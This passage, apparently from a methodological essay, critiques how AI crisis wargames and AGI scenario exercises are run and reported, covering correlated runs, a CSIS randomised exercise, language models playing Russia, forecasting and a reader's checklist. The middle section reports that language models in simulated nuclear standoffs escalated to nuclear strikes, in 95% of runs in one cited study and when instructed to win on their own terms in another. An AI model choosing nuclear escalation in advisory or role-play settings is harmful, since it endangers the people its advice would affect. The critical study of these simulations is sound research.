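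All these figures assume independent runs, which no exercise in the table had. The Robot Insurgency groups heard nearly the same briefing from the same organisers, and most of the players were analysts. If the briefing nudged players towards a particular choice, it nudged all four groups. Running more groups would average out the quirks of individual players but would not remove a bias built into the design.

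Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If we assume a modest correlation of 0.2 for illustration, the 43 games are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and the lowest compatible rate falls from 92% to about 45%. More games from the same team could never raise that equivalent number above 1/*r*, or five. A second team with its own rules and different players would therefore add more information than another 43 games from the first.

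### Changing one thing at random

To find out what caused a behaviour, an organiser can change one condition and randomly assign players to the different versions. *Algorithmic Stability* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran this way in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that opinions about real ones would interfere less.

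Both groups read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and their objectives. Only the intelligence on Purple State's use of AI differed. One group knew how extensively Purple State used AI, and the other knew only that it did. CSIS had scripted Purple State's moves, which grew more violent over three rounds, from a standoff to widespread missile strikes. In each round, players chose from a menu of 24 responses.

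Most of the comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The exception came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes and the others preferred a more aggressive response with conventional weapons. Both groups faced identical attacks, so the difference in what they knew about the AI is a plausible cause. RAND's results don't allow that kind of inference, because its groups differed in who attended and the organisers adjusted the scenario between runs.

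The finding is still fragile. CSIS describes at least six comparisons. Even if the intelligence had no effect, six independent comparisons would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Players also discussed their choices with others in the room, so one persuasive speaker could have swayed a whole group.

The comparisons that showed no difference are weak evidence too. With about 14 players in each group, even a gap between 25% and 75% on a yes-or-no choice would be statistically significant only about four times in five. CSIS nevertheless concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but 29 players are far too few to establish that. It does acknowledge that the study needs more observations, a wider range of participants and more players from outside the United States.

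A larger experiment seems feasible. An organiser would need about 58 groups for each version, or 116 in total, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75%. RAND, which reports hundreds of AGI simulations, could randomly choose which groups get the quick attribution it already planned to try.

### Language models as players

Officials are hard to assemble in such numbers, so some researchers are trying out language models as players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has the economic rights. The game's five turns covered about a day.

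The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the model's moves coherent and often realistic. For example, it invented a legal justification for the platform, and the allies had to debate how to answer it. But the reviewers thought the model played too rationally. It made no nuclear threats and never overreacted. It also proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which didn't seem to serve any Russian aim.

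According to Wolfe, Russia's caution in the game came partly from the prompt, which penalised escalation. The game is therefore weak evidence that Russia would be cautious in reality. It was also a single game, played with a model well behind those of late 2026.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that changing the instructions could have a much larger effect. Their models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again when one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

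Other research had suggested that such escalation is almost inevitable. League and Dawson cite work by Kenneth Payne in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Some analysts attribute the escalation to training data, which contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect it comes from the objectives that a game gives its players. They admit that they ran too few games to settle the question, and that their game also differed from Payne's by letting the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

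More runs of the same game wouldn't settle it either. Suppose a model used nuclear weapons in 950 out of 1,000 runs. The true rate for that model with those instructions would very probably be between 93% and 97%. But if changing one sentence in the instructions could bring the rate close to zero, we couldn't use that narrow range to predict what a president would do. As with games between people, the rules may have produced the result. Copies of one model also share whatever faults it acquired in training, so a thousand of them can't be treated as a thousand independent advisers.

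Models are more useful for testing a game before people play it. An organiser could run the alert-system exercise hundreds of times overnight with different wording, objectives and menus to see which changes alter the outcome. If changing a single sentence switches the outcome between peace and war, the organiser should vary that sentence when officials play.

Before using models as substitutes for officials, researchers would have to compare the two in the same game or test models against real decisions. Older crises are a poor test because a model's training data may include their outcomes. The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 would be a better test for any model whose training ended before then. A researcher could describe the situation as it stood in November and ask the model whom the US government would tell, in what order, and how much it would tell them.

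### Who is missing, who pays and who writes the report

Participants are people the organisers know who could spare the time. Mellers and colleagues report that even in the forecasting tournament, which recruited volunteers from around the world, 76% of forecasters were American and 83% were male. Nobody represented China in Robot Insurgency. Practitioners can reasonably reply that senior officials rarely give up a whole day and that no government would let Chinese officials watch it discuss its emergency plans. Mixed groups are possible, as in Dalian, but the scenario there avoided the region's current disputes.

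The format affects what players do. League and Dawson say that games give people a strong bias towards action that real life doesn't. Players who have set aside two hours to respond to a crisis are unlikely to decide to wait. Organisers could include waiting in every list of options and have one player argue for it.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the American defence department, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York supported the 2023 crisis games. CSIS disclosed this support, and sponsorship doesn't make a finding wrong. CSIS recommended that the national security community "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and start building AI tools for crises. That advice may be sound, but it doesn't follow from 29 people's reactions to a rival's AI.

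The people who design an exercise usually also write the report on it, as they did for *Intelligence Rising*. Wolfe wrote for the institute that drafted the model's instructions and ran the game, though it asked outside experts on Russia to judge the results.

Practitioners can also reasonably reply that nobody understands an exercise better than its designers, that outside evaluation costs money, and that many sessions are meant to teach or explore rather than prove anything. League and Dawson, who want games to work like scientific experiments, accept that teaching and exploratory games are useful and that small samples reflect real limits on resources. This defence holds as long as the report's claims are equally modest. Organisers can help keep them modest by writing down the expected results beforehand and having an outsider take the notes.

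### What forecasters can add

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have similar problems. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) points out that nobody could score such forecasts because AGI, as the review defines it, had not arrived. Influential forecasting models usually come from one team or one person, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. The review also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

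Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends that governments treat AGI the same way. This is sensible for cheap preparations, but for expensive ones the review's call for conditional forecasts is more helpful. A minister given only a 20% probability can't tell whether any decision would change it. Forecasters could instead estimate how likely the largest member is to leave the alert system if the others adopt binding rules and if they don't. A scenario exercise can suggest which conditions to ask about.

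The review also reports that some sceptics warn that a scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is plausible. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Players who have just played through all ten may find it hard to believe that the chance is so low.

Sarma and colleagues want signposts to be explicit triggers for reassessing a policy, but they are wary of thresholds that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, and supposedly difficult tests have become too easy for them, without any dramatic change in policy. People also disagree at the time about what each milestone means. This supports having a signpost prompt a meeting, as in the alert system's test messages, and leaving the decision to those who attend.

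The review adds that forecasts can change what they predict, for example by attracting investment. Exercises can do the same, which makes it hard to judge them by whether their predictions come true. If players discover that they can't reach Beijing and their government then sets up a direct line, a later crisis in which the line works doesn't prove the exercise wrong. A weakness that goes unfixed doesn't prove the exercise useless either, since the government may know about it and lack the will to fix it.

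Language models wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The review isn't systematic, so it may have missed relevant work. RAND also runs the best-known AGI exercises, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether scenario planning is worthwhile.

### A checklist for reading a report

1. **What is the claim?** "Players couldn't reach Beijing" describes a possible weakness, while "China would refuse to help" predicts what a government would do.
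2. **How many runs were there, and how many showed the result?** "Most groups" could mean three out of four or thirty out of forty.
3. **What did the runs have in common?** Look for the same designers, facilitators and circle of participants.
4. **Who took part?** The report should count participants by country and type of employer, and say which governments the players had to imagine.
5. **Can you read the scenario and the players' instructions?** Without them, you can't tell a finding from something that the organisers wrote in.
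6. **Could the players have succeeded, or chosen to wait?** If neither was possible, failure and drastic action prove little.
7. **Did anybody check the weakness outside the room?** A call to the responsible agency may show that the missing plan exists.
8. **If the report compares groups, did chance decide who got which version?** Count all the comparisons, including those that found nothing.
9. **If language models played, does the result survive a change of model and wording?** The number of runs doesn't answer this.
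10. **Did the organisers test what participants had learned, and test it again later?** Satisfaction scores don't count.
11. **Who paid, who wrote the report, and do the recommendations follow from the results?** Try to trace each recommendation back to something that happened in the exercise.
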